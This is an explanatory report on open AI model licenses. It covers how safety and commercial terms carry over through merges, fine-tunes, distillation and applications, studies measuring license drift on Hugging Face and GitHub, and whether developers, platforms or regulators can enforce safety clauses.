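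The experiments in the paper *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used seven base models under four sets of terms. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 were under Apache 2.0, but the smallest one used, with 3 billion parameters, was under a research license for noncommercial use. A company that switched to that version to save memory would lose the right to sell its product. Gemma's code was under Apache 2.0, but its weights were not. The paper warns against applying one model family's obligations to another family's adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model.

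### Merging a Llama derivative with an OpenRAIL derivative

Suppose a developer in Canada wants to merge two fine-tuned language models and put the result in a note-taking application licensed under version 3 of the GPL. One model is based on Llama 4, and the other on a model licensed under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M. Many pairs of models are too different to merge, but assume these two are similar enough.

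She can do the merge on her own computer, because both licenses let her modify the models. She must already avoid every use on either list of banned uses, including medical advice, which OpenRAIL-M bans. A developer in the European Union could not do the merge, because she has no rights in Llama 4. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model would first need a separate license.

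Publishing the merged weights triggers most of the duties. Under Meta's terms, she has to include a copy of the Llama agreement, display "Built with Llama" and choose a name that starts with "Llama". Under BigScience's, she has to pass on OpenRAIL-M with its thirteen restrictions, keep the notices and mark the files she changed. Meeting both sets of duties is tedious but possible. Duan and colleagues compared 37 licenses and found that neither OpenRAIL-M nor Meta's licenses up to Llama 3.1 stop people from adding terms when they republish a derivative.

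She can't label the merged model as Apache 2.0 alone. *hugging face licensing* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, mentions models trained with Llama that have this label. RedMonk considers it impermissible because nobody can pass on rights they don't have.

The plan may fail at the application, depending on how she packages it. Suppose the application contains other people's GPL code. If she builds the weights into the program so that the two form a single work, the GPL requires her to license all of it under the GPL. She can't, because OpenRAIL-M and Meta's agreement both require restrictions that the GPL bans, and because she has no right to offer Meta's weights under the GPL. She may still use the program herself, but she can't distribute it.

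She could instead ship the application without the weights and let users download them separately. The GPL would then cover the code and the model licenses would cover the model, since the two are arguably separate works. This is probably the best solution, though it isn't certain to work, because the GPL was written with code in mind and it is unclear how far it extends to weights that a program can't work without. If she had written all the code herself, she could also add an exception for the model, but she can't add one to other people's code.

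She could also run the application on her own server and let people use it through a browser. GPL version 3 doesn't count a hosted service as distribution, so its duties wouldn't apply. OpenRAIL-M does count it, so she would still have to pass on the thirteen restrictions. If the program were under the AGPL, a related license for network software, and she had modified it, she would have to offer users the source code, and the conflict could return.

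A user of the note-taking application gets the same program and the same model whether or not the weights come as a separate download. Repackaging them this way resolves the conflict between the GPL and OpenRAIL-M but makes nobody safer or less safe. It mainly takes up the developer's time and requires legal advice.

### How ModelGo traces a chain of licenses

Compatibility tables for ordinary software are a poor guide to cases like this. Jewitt and colleagues observe that these tables cannot represent a ban on military use. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found that license practices on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, differ significantly from those on Hugging Face. *ModelGo* (2024) introduced a tool for machine learning projects and tried it on five cases. Duan and colleagues then built a more elaborate, three-stage version called the MG Analyzer.

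First, the user describes the project in a short Python script, which the tool turns into a graph. The graph shows each work (a model, dataset or program) with its form and license, and actions such as training, modifying or combining.

In the second stage, the tool applies rules that the researchers wrote from the text of each license. It classifies the result of each action under the original license, for example as a derivative or an independent work, and this determines which license the result needs. It repeats this until everything in the chain has a license. It also works out which rights each action requires. Training a model requires the rights to use and modify it, and if the model is made of several smaller ones, the developer needs those rights for each one.

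Finally, the user says how she plans to publish the result, and the tool reports problems at three levels. Notices cover routine duties such as keeping the original license. Warnings include use restrictions that the result inherits. Errors include missing rights and contradictory terms. There are separate errors for restrictions that violate the GPL's freedoms, for those that violate the freedoms of Creative Commons licenses, and for using Llama 2 or 3 output in models outside the Llama family. For the note-taking application, the tool would presumably produce several notices, a warning about forbidden uses and, if the weights were part of the program, the GPL error.

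In the researchers' test, the tool's results depended on whether the developer sold access to a combined model or only its output. The researchers combined a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL with Chinese language models under the GPL. The tool put the combination under the AGPL, which is compatible with the GPL, and warned that anyone selling it as a service must disclose the source. The warning disappeared when they changed the plan to selling text the combination had generated. They also combined two models under noncommercial Creative Commons licenses. The tool reported errors for selling access to that combination but not for selling its output.

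These reports are best treated as issues for a lawyer to review. Licenses written for code barely cover model weights, so the tool has a setting that treats weights as source code. Duan and colleagues left it on to catch as many risks as possible, and they say turning it off would produce fewer reports. A court might reject that comparison. The tool also needs an accurate account of how a model was built, and the records on Hugging Face are often incomplete.

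### What Duan and colleagues mean by mismatch, proliferation and conflict

*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of standard licenses leads developers to break license terms. It divides the problems into license mismatch, license proliferation and license conflict.

Mismatch means publishing a model under a license written for something else, such as software or creative works. MixLoRA, an example from the 2024 paper, is labeled Apache 2.0, but its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 on a dataset under a noncommercial Creative Commons license. Its terms therefore come from a software license, a model license and a content license, none of which was written to work with the others. Mismatch alone seems fairly harmless when the license is permissive. Apache 2.0 imposes so few conditions that it seldom matters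 whether a distilled model counts as a derivative. Under the GPL it matters a lot, because a company that distributes a derivative has to put it under the GPL too.

"License proliferation" usually means growth in the number of licenses, but Duan and colleagues use it to mean the spread of copyleft terms from a model to its derivatives, and the violations and inconsistencies that result. They complain about developers who failed to keep a copyleft license or who inherited two incompatible ones.

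They also use "conflict" for more than cases where one term requires what another prohibits. For example, the tool by Han and colleagues, from the same group, reports a conflict when someone publishes a derivative of a model whose license bans derivatives. That breaches a single license, and the developer could have complied by not publishing. The tool also reports a conflict when someone claims a Llama license for a model with no official Llama ancestor, which may be only a wrong label.

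*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count of incompatible licenses along chains of models. In the three most common problems, a later developer replaced noncommercial terms with commercial ones, AI-specific restrictions with ordinary licenses, or share-alike terms with different terms. In all three, the developer could usually have complied by keeping the original terms.

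True contradictions are therefore probably much rarer than reported "conflicts." Jewitt and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a license the later developer could have used instead, and it found at least one for 86.4 percent of the violations between models and applications. Some of the rest can't be fixed by changing the license. For example, if a model's training data was for noncommercial use only, a company that wants to sell an application built on the model has to pick another model, according to the researchers.

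This weakens but doesn't defeat Duan and colleagues' case for standard licenses. Someone who puts an Apache label on a Llama model has ignored one license rather than struggled to reconcile several, and might ignore a standard license just as easily. How often people drop terms like this doesn't show whether they could have kept them. Duan and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, because they have drafted their own family of model licenses. Their argument is more persuasive for models like the one with 19 ancestors, whose developer would have had to read a great deal to get the label right.

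### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek's distilled models show how a permissive label can be accurate and still mislead people. DeepSeek made them by further training existing Llama and Qwen models on text generated by its own model R1, which is under the MIT license. Chae and colleagues note that the distilled models are subject to both the MIT license and the terms of the models they started from.

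The MIT license doesn't conflict with Meta's Llama license, since MIT requires and prohibits almost nothing. But MIT can't permit what Meta's license prohibits, so a distilled model based on Llama remains subject to Meta's acceptable use policy and naming rules. A distilled model based on a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 has hardly any restrictions. Two models from the same developer, made in the same way and both labeled MIT, can therefore differ in whether they have safety clauses at all, and a company that reads only the MIT license will miss the difference.

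Here the license terms came from the student model, whose weights DeepSeek used as a starting point. Terms could also come from the teacher under BigScience's definition of a derivative, which covers distillation. If R1 had been under OpenRAIL-M, the distilled Llama model would have had to carry both BigScience's restrictions and Meta's.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) uses FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is labeled Apache 2.0. Because the model derives from Llama 3.1, the paper treats it as subject to Meta's license as well. When in doubt, it is sensible to treat a derivative's label as adding to its parents' terms rather than replacing them.

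### Stable Diffusion 3 on Civitai

Unclear terms can stop people from using a model even when no licenses conflict. In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator, under a noncommercial license, with a paid license for commercial users. Within days Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned every model based on it. Civitai said the license was unclear and might give Stability AI too much control over models other people had fine-tuned.

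Civitai's ban also applied to models trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 3, even if they were built from an older model and used none of the new weights. Civitai couldn't be sure which models the license covered, so it removed any that the license might cover. People couldn't share those models on the site, just as if the license had prohibited them.

The dispute was mostly about money and control, not the safety clauses. In July, Stability AI replaced the license with one that allowed free commercial use for anyone with annual revenue under $1 million.

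## How often safety terms are lost as models are reused

Most safety clauses in a model's license are missing from the applications that use the model, at least in the files where the next developer would look for them. It is much less clear how many of these omissions breach a license. Researchers call the loss or replacement of terms during reuse "license drift", and their estimates of it vary enormously depending on what they count.

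### Tracing models from Hugging Face to GitHub

Jewitt and colleagues (2025) followed licenses from datasets through models to finished applications. They collected metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face in April 2025. They linked datasets to models using the tags in which some models name their training datasets. To find applications, they searched GitHub for Python files containing the full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base", of any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes.

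A model's name can appear in a file that never runs the model, such as in a comment, so the researchers analyzed the structure of the code and looked for any of 11,000 known ways to load or run a model. They found 136,375 repositories (project folders on GitHub) that together use 6,999 of the models. They then used ScanCode, a scanning program, to identify the licenses in each repository's license and notice files.

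To judge the links, the researchers built a tool called LicenseRec. It sorts licenses into categories, including permissive, copyleft, noncommercial and AI-specific, and looks up each pair in a compatibility matrix, a table showing which licenses can follow which. For ordinary software licenses, the researchers used a matrix from the Open Source Automation Development Lab. They added Creative Commons's official rules and their own rules based on a reading of AI licenses. When a pair is incompatible, LicenseRec suggests replacement licenses.

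LicenseRec flagged 35.5 percent of links between models and applications as violations (128,568 of 362,424). In 84.9 percent of these, the model had an AI-specific license and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of applications built on models with AI-specific licenses had an AI-specific license themselves. The violation rate for links between datasets and models was 17.5 percent.

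### An MIT license on the code around a model

The 35.5 percent that Jewitt and colleagues describe as relicensing under permissive terms probably includes many cases where nobody relicensed the model. The researchers compared the model's license with the licenses in the application's repository, and many of these repositories probably don't contain the model. A program that loads a model by its Hugging Face name normally downloads the weights from there when somebody runs it, so an MIT license in the program's repository covers only the developer's own code.

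The researchers' rule requires an application to include the model's license terms "even if the application's own code is under a different license". A violation therefore means roughly that the application uses a model with an AI-specific license, but the scanner found no such license in the application's files.

Whether that is a breach depends on what the model's license requires and what the developer did. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M requires people who distribute the model or a derivative to pass on its restrictions. A student who publishes a script that fetches such a model from Hugging Face has arguably distributed neither. A company that runs the same script as a public website has distributed the model, because the license counts hosting as distribution. But it could pass on the restrictions in its terms of service, which the researchers didn't examine.

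A preliminary finding in the same study supports the innocent explanation. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5 percent of repositories that use proprietary models through an API also have permissive licenses. The developers of these repositories never had the weights, so they can't have relicensed them. They presumably chose a common license for their own code, and developers who use open-weight models probably do the same.

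The retention rates are easier to interpret next to how common each kind of license is on GitHub:

| Kind of license on the model | Applications with the same kind of license | Share of all licenses found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Noncommercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If developers ignored the model's license when choosing one for their code, the two columns would be about equal, as they nearly are for permissive licenses. The other kinds carry over to the code somewhat more often than chance would predict, either because some developers follow the model's terms or because people who like a certain license also prefer models that have it. For AI-specific licenses, both figures are close to zero because hardly anyone puts a model license on code.

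The 35.5 percent figure is probably much higher than the actual rate of breach. The 0.4 percent still matters for safety, because a person who copies and runs one of these repositories may get the model automatically without seeing the list of forbidden uses, even when everyone has complied with the license.

### One rule behind most of the violations

Jewitt and colleagues also checked the same links against two older matrices. The violation rate between models and applications fell from 35.5 to 3.2 percent with the matrix from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, and to 1.1 percent with the matrix from PeaTMOSS, a 2024 study of how software projects use models. The older matrices miss the terms of AI licenses, but the comparison also shows how much of the result depends on a single rule.

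At least 110,701 of the 128,568 violations involve a model with an AI-specific license and an application with another kind of license. Without these, the rate would be about 4.9 percent, fairly close to the European figure. Between datasets and models, where AI-specific licenses cause few of the violations, the rate is 12.1 percent under the European matrix and 17.5 percent under LicenseRec. The two differ mainly on whether an application has to carry the model's terms.

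None of these percentages measures how often licenses are breached. To estimate that, someone would have to check a sample of the flagged applications to see whether each contains the weights or runs as a public service, and whether the model's terms appear anywhere a user would see them.

LicenseRec could fix 86.4 percent of the violations by choosing another license for the application. Under the same rule, however, an application that only calls a model could usually keep its code under MIT and just add a copy of the model's license. Most of these violations therefore look easy to fix, if the developer knows about them and cares.

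### Fine-tuned models that change license

Derivative models are a better place to look for real breaches, because a fine-tuned model contains a modified copy of its parent's weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The license changed in 14.98 percent of the 320,065 links between a parent and a child, or about 48,000 cases.

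The 15 percent rate is far lower than the rate of drift between models and applications, which suggests that the near-total loss there comes partly from comparing model licenses with code licenses. The 15 percent is an average over all licenses, and permissive ones are the most common, so the rate for licenses with safety clauses could be much higher. But some of the changes are harmless, such as when a child model adds restrictions to a permissive parent license.

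Laufer and colleagues then ranked the 20 most common licenses so that as many changes as possible went from a license earlier in the order to one later in it. If the changes were random, only about half would go in that direction even in the best order, but 84 percent did. Google's Gemma license came first, followed by the licenses for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and two OpenRAIL licenses. MIT was ninth, Apache 2.0 thirteenth and version 3 of the GPL nineteenth.

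Models under the Gemma license changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google's terms require anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, so a Gemma derivative labeled only "MIT" looks much more like a breach than an MIT-licensed script does. But the label alone doesn't prove a breach, because the developer could have included the agreement as a separate file.

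Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and behavioral pressures toward openness outweigh the threat of legal enforcement. Another possible explanation is that developers who let their training software write the model card never made a decision about the license. In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 30 percent of derivative models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's.

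Blank license fields are another obstacle. Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the license fields were empty in a set of 317,133 language models. They trained classifiers to guess the missing licenses from each model's tags and configuration file, which describes its structure. With these guesses, they could trace 131,356 license chains instead of 60,965. The proportion of incompatible license patterns rose only from 34.8 to 36.8 percent. About a fifth of the incompatibilities went from a license with AI-specific restrictions to an ordinary license.

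The unlabeled models may be worse than the labeled ones, because people who leave the field blank may well be more careless about licenses in general. The classifiers were trained on models whose developers had filled in the field, so they would tend to reproduce those developers' habits and could miss the difference.

### MIT and Apache 2.0 labels without the license text

Developers also neglect the simplest and most standard licenses. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models and datasets labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause included the license text and copyright notices that these licenses require people to keep. They use "permissive washing" to mean applying such a label without the required documents.

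They started from 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 28,724 of these chains, all three had one of the permissive licenses. The researchers then scanned the files for at least 90 percent of the license's text and for a copyright notice naming an owner:

| | Number checked | Had the license text | Had both text and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
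| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations on Hugging Face had both the license text and a notice. Ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain this, since many of these organizations have legal departments.

The researchers attribute the difference in compliance to the design of the two sites. GitHub is organized around files, and developers there by convention put a file named LICENSE in the main folder. On Hugging Face, developers usually enter the license as a line of metadata in the model card, and the site doesn't check that the license text is included. This explanation seems right, because the licenses are the same on both sites and compliance differs so much.

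Next, the researchers checked whether copyright notices from the few datasets and models with complete documents survived in what people built from them. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from datasets to models (27.6 percent) and in 121 of 2,104 links from models to applications (5.75 percent). The search ignored differences in punctuation and capitalization but would have missed a reworded notice.

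These figures need some of the same caution as the 35.5 percent. An application that downloads a model at run time doesn't necessarily redistribute it, so it may have no duty to keep the notice. A developer who publishes their own model without the license text doesn't breach their own license either. The omission mainly causes trouble for the next person, who has to pass on a document they never received. Still, the findings seriously weaken the case that standard wording will produce compliance by itself. Most people who label their models "MIT" don't include the license text, even though MIT is about as short, familiar and undemanding as a license can be.

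### License laundering

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how license labels change along 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications. They use "license laundering" to describe both cases where a work with no declared license leads to one with a definite license and cases where one kind of license replaces another. The term suggests intent, but the researchers measured only labels, and many of the changes are probably accidents.

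In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared license. For example, 1,656 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text-processing model labeled Apache 2.0. Its page lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms. The top tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model with a definite license follows a dataset without one. A few dataset owners could therefore clear up much of the uncertainty by choosing a license.

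The other 87,639 chains had a known kind of license at every step, and 37.5 percent of them lost at least one kind. Most of the losses happened between the dataset and the model. Only 13.6 percent of the chains lost a kind of license between the model and the application. The law is unsettled on whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on it, so some model developers may have had no terms to pass on.

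In the later study, AI-specific licenses were kept in 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application, about ten times the 0.4 percent in the 2025 study. Copyleft licenses were kept in 39.0 percent, compared with 25.3 percent in the 2025 study. The later sample was smaller and included only models that disclose their training data, which just 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face do. AI-specific terms seldom appeared in the application in either study, but the rate depends heavily on the sample.

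### Whether differences in wording cause the loss

Standard terms do not seem to survive much better than bespoke ones, which suggests that the variety of bespoke terms is not the main reason people drop them. Creative Commons licenses have had fixed names and wording for years, yet only 1.7 percent of applications kept a model's share-alike terms and only 6.7 percent kept its noncommercial terms. The missing MIT and Apache texts also support this conclusion.

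Copyleft stands out at 25.3 percent partly because people often choose the GPL for code whatever model they use. It no longer stands out after adjusting for how common each kind of license is on GitHub. By that measure, copyleft appears about four times as often as expected by chance, compared with about three times for share-alike and seven times for noncommercial.

The laundering audit suggests that licenses are kept most often where people are used to seeing them. AI-specific licenses were kept in 55.8 percent of the steps from dataset to model, compared with only 0.9 percent for copyleft licenses. Copyleft did far better at the next step, from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that copyleft comes from software, where compliance tools have supported it for decades, while conventional tools cannot handle bans on particular uses. If the lack of tools is the main reason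 safety terms are lost, software that recognizes a safety clause and copies it automatically would help more than better wording. Standardization could still help indirectly, because such software would be easier to write for one standard clause than for dozens of custom ones.

The researchers also suggest convenience, limited awareness of licensing and platforms' default settings as explanations. They think some developers who can't satisfy the terms put a permissive label on their work anyway. That would support standard clauses if the terms can't be satisfied because they conflict with each other, but not if the developer just wants to sell a product built on a noncommercial model.

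None of these studies can show whether belonging to a family of similar licenses protects a safety clause, because they put RAILs and bespoke licenses such as Meta's in the same category. The closest available figure is for StarCoder, the BigCode project's code model, which has an OpenRAIL license. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a known license, 314 dropped the AI-specific license. About 2 percent kept it, compared with 4.2 percent for the category as a whole. One model is weak evidence, but it gives no sign of such protection.

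To test whether bespoke wording affects how often safety terms are lost, researchers could count how often developers of fine-tuned models keep a parent model's OpenRAIL license and how often they keep a bespoke license with similar restrictions. Fine-tuned models suit this test because the duty to pass on terms is clearest for them. For a fair comparison, the parent models should be equally popular and do the same kind of task, since people who fine-tune image generators may have different habits from people who fine-tune language models. Both licenses should also be equally easy to select on the site.

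An even better study would follow individual developers who have fine-tuned models under both kinds of license, because a careless developer is presumably careless with both. The dataset from Laufer and colleagues is public and includes each model's author, parent and license, so researchers could do much of this now. They would also have to open the files, because a model's label can be wrong even when its folder contains the right license.

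That comparison would cover only one license at a time. To find out whether mixing licenses causes more safety terms to be lost, researchers could compare merged models whose parents have the same license with merged models whose parents have different ones. If fragmentation adds to the loss, the second group should lose clearly more terms.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A dispute in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has met even a one-sentence license duty. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer named Fynn found out within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic, which contained a model identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor executives confirmed the connection and said that leaving it out had been a mistake. Cursor's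 *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes how the company trained it further on code.

Kimi K2.5's modified MIT license has a display rule like Kimi K2's. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Cursor's revenue was above the rule's threshold, but its interface showed only "Composer 2". Moonshot AI at first raised concerns about a possible license violation.

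Moonshot AI then changed its tone. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor didn't give the credit that the public license appears to require, but a separate agreement like this can replace the public license's terms, so Cursor may never have owed the credit. Outsiders can't tell without the text of the agreement.

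License fragmentation is a poor explanation for Cursor's failure to give credit. The license was the familiar MIT text with one added condition, and Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, could easily have had a lawyer read it. VentureBeat suspects Cursor left out the credit because it wanted investors to see it as an AI research company and because some customers are wary of Chinese models, and a standard clause would not remove either motive.

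The missing term was a commercial clause, but a safety clause could be lost in the same way. If Kimi K2.5 had come with a list of forbidden uses, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to look for it, because they didn't know they were using Kimi. They found out only because Cursor had left the model's identifier visible. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked the kind of interception that revealed it.

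## Who can enforce a safety clause

As of December 2024, developers do not seem to have sued anyone for breaking a safety clause. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, knew of no such case when they wrote *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). There were plenty of possible defendants. The licenses of image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent, and many people have used the models to do so. Henderson and Lemley think developers are more likely to have held back because they might lose than because of the cost, since the companies that wrote the terms include some of the largest in the world.

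If so, developers have to rely mostly on sites that host models, government agencies and large customers to get people to obey their safety clauses.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and nobody can use copyright law to enforce the conditions in a license.

Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, partly because US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register an image that a model generated from a prompt alone. It compares the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the machine decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley see training as similar, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures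 or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no programmer typed them, so copyright may cover model weights too. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, just like someone who pirates a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that software translates source code that a person wrote into object code, while weights have no human-written original. This seems right, but a court would still have to decide how much control over the weights makes someone an author. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have some control, since researchers have trained models to take a particular political viewpoint.

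Developers have a few weak fallback arguments. They could claim copyright in the training dataset as a collection, but they usually scraped the data from the internet, and US law protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged its contents creatively. They could also train the model to memorize text they wrote, then claim that every copy of the model contains that text. But AI companies are defending themselves against authors and artists by denying that models contain copies of their training data, and winning this argument would undermine that defense. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

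In 2026, Chae and colleagues found that there was still no settled precedent on copyright in model weights. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts outside the US, in Canada and the European Union.

### Jacobsen v. Katzer

If copyright protects weights, the best precedent for developers is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Jacobsen released model train control software under an open source license, and Katzer's company copied parts of it without the required notices. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the license terms were "enforceable copyright conditions".

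Some license terms are conditions, which limit the permission itself, so a person who breaks one is copying without permission and infringes copyright. Other terms are only covenants, or promises, and breaking one may be a breach of contract but isn't infringement. The difference matters for models that pass through many hands, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who infringes, including people who never agreed to the license.

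*Jacobsen* may not help much with safety clauses, though, because the terms in that case concerned how people copied and distributed the software. Henderson and Lemley point out that only terms tied directly to the copyright permission count as conditions, citing *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which another appeals court required a connection between the broken term and the owner's rights under copyright. A pass-through duty has this connection because it governs distribution. The connection is more doubtful for a ban on harassment. Someone who uses a model to write threatening messages does wrong by sending them, and may not have made any copy that the license didn't allow. A court could therefore accept that weights have copyright protection, enforce the duty to pass on the list of forbidden uses, and still treat the list itself as a set of promises rather than conditions.

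### People who never agreed to the terms

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Agreement is easy to show when people must click to accept the terms. Henderson and Lemley found that Meta and Stability AI required this before anyone could download Llama or Stable Diffusion from their official pages.

US courts are more skeptical of terms that a site merely links to. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software from a web page that mentioned the license only below the download button. The court held that they hadn't agreed to it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a link to the terms appeared on every page of the bookseller's site, but the court held that this wasn't enough to bind a customer who had no other notice of them. According to Henderson and Lemley, most courts accept a conspicuous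 link that gives people reasonable notice. But Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen would presumably fail even this undemanding test for someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face, where nothing refers to it.

The bigger problem is enforcing the terms after the first download. Suppose a man accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads the result labeled only with an MIT license. Meta can sue him for breaking his promise to pass the terms on. But a woman who downloads his version has promised Meta nothing, and if there is no copyright in the weights, it is hard to see what Meta could sue her for. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a developer's terms can bind at most the people who deal with the developer.

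The losses described in "How often safety terms are lost as models are reused" are more serious if weights lack copyright protection, because one careless upload may leave the original developer unable to enforce the terms against anyone further down the chain. If weights are protected, later users aren't freed from the terms when a developer drops them.

Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, because they find that federal copyright law overrides state contract law in such cases. The outcome depends on where in the country the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley expect commercial clauses against building competing models to be the least enforceable, because they may also conflict with antitrust law. Some narrowly written safety clauses have a better chance. But a developer usually has more reason to sue a competitor than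 a stranger who uses its model to harass someone.

Henderson and Lemley expected developers to try to enforce their terms in court before long. They advise policymakers to be skeptical of promises of private enforcement until a developer does so and gets a ruling.

### A usage policy beside Apache 2.0

A developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0 with a separate acceptable use policy, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, has an additional problem because the license already allows what the policy forbids.

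Chae and colleagues explain this from the text of the Apache license. Section 2 grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose. Section 4 lists everything people have to do when they redistribute it, such as including the license and keeping the notices. Following a usage policy isn't on the list. They also cite section 9 as showing that nobody has to accept the license. Their argument works without this point, and they seem to have confused Apache's section 9, which is about warranties, with section 9 of GPLv3.

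The developer could try to turn the policy into a separate contract, for instance by showing it on a site and making people click "I agree" before they download the weights. Anyone who clicks has arguably promised to follow the policy. But Apache 2.0 lets them give copies to anyone on the license's own terms, and those recipients haven't promised anything. A developer who wants the restrictions to bind later recipients too has to put them in the license. One way is to revise Apache 2.0 and attach an acceptable use policy, but the result is no longer Apache 2.0.

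The developer also cannot change its mind about a model it has already released, because the rights in section 2 are irrevocable. Licenses with safety clauses have a milder version of the same problem. If someone finds a new way to misuse a model, the developer can add a ban to the next version of the license, but existing users can keep using the model under the old one, as the blog post *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* points out.

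### What a developer can see after the download

Even if a clause is legally enforceable, a developer can't enforce it against someone it can't find. API providers can monitor their customers, although Henderson and Lemley note that this may involve looking at confidential information. Chae and colleagues write that once people have the weights on their own computers, developers often have no practical way to monitor what they do.

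Developers can still find public uses of their models, such as a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, a website that advertises fake nude images, or a commercial product that reveals which model it uses, as Cursor's did. But developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, such as a man generating threatening messages on his laptop.

The blog post adds that most of the harm may already have happened by the time a developer learns of a violation. Ending the license only withdraws permission to use the model, which does little to stop someone who still has the file and is willing to use it without permission.

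Technical safeguards don't fill this gap. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights disabled its safety training. Developers also don't build safeguards for everything their terms forbid. Some terms prohibit using a model for professional advice, but Henderson and Lemley found that the models readily answered medical, legal and financial questions.

Safety clauses therefore mostly influence people who have something to lose and somebody to warn them, such as companies with lawyers. This is still useful, because a company can harm many people without meaning to. For example, DeepSeek's older license restricted automated decisions, and a bank's lawyers would probably have noticed this before the bank let the model reject loan applications by itself. The same license would not have stopped a determined fraudster, who is already breaking the law and has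 no reason to worry about breaching a contract.

### Hosting platforms

Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits are often impractical but argue that a clause can set a norm even if nobody can enforce it in court. They propose that hosting sites make people acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, give users a way to report misuse, and show well-documented models more prominently. Sites could also remove or restrict models that people have repeatedly misused.

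It isn't clear how well these proposals would work. Chae and colleagues themselves list the effect on misuse as an open question and suggest comparing misuse rates between models with more and less complete documentation. This would be hard to study because the best-documented models tend to come from a few large companies, and their models may differ from others in many other ways.

Still, platforms have an advantage over developers because they can delete a file from their own servers for breaking their own rules, regardless of who owns the weights. Civitai's temporary ban on Stable Diffusion 3 models showed how quickly a site can act, though safety wasn't the reason.

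Removal works much less well once copies have spread. In March 2023, Meta began sending takedown requests about unofficial copies of its first Llama model under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask sites to remove infringing material. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. These requests also depend on the weights being protected by copyright, so a developer that sends many of them risks having to defend that claim in court.

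Companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them are probably best placed to enforce a safety clause. Like any API provider, they can investigate a customer and close the account. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M also requires them to pass its restrictions on to their customers. But they earn money from every request, so they may not look very hard for violations unless someone else pressures them. Their customers can also move to a less careful host or run the model themselves.

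### Regulators

A regulator can punish harmful conduct without relying on a license. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to create intimate images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley note that, by contrast, the developers of such models hadn't sued anyone. They conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid, rather than companies through their terms of use.

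More public agencies are taking on this work. In November 2026, New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring, a law firm.

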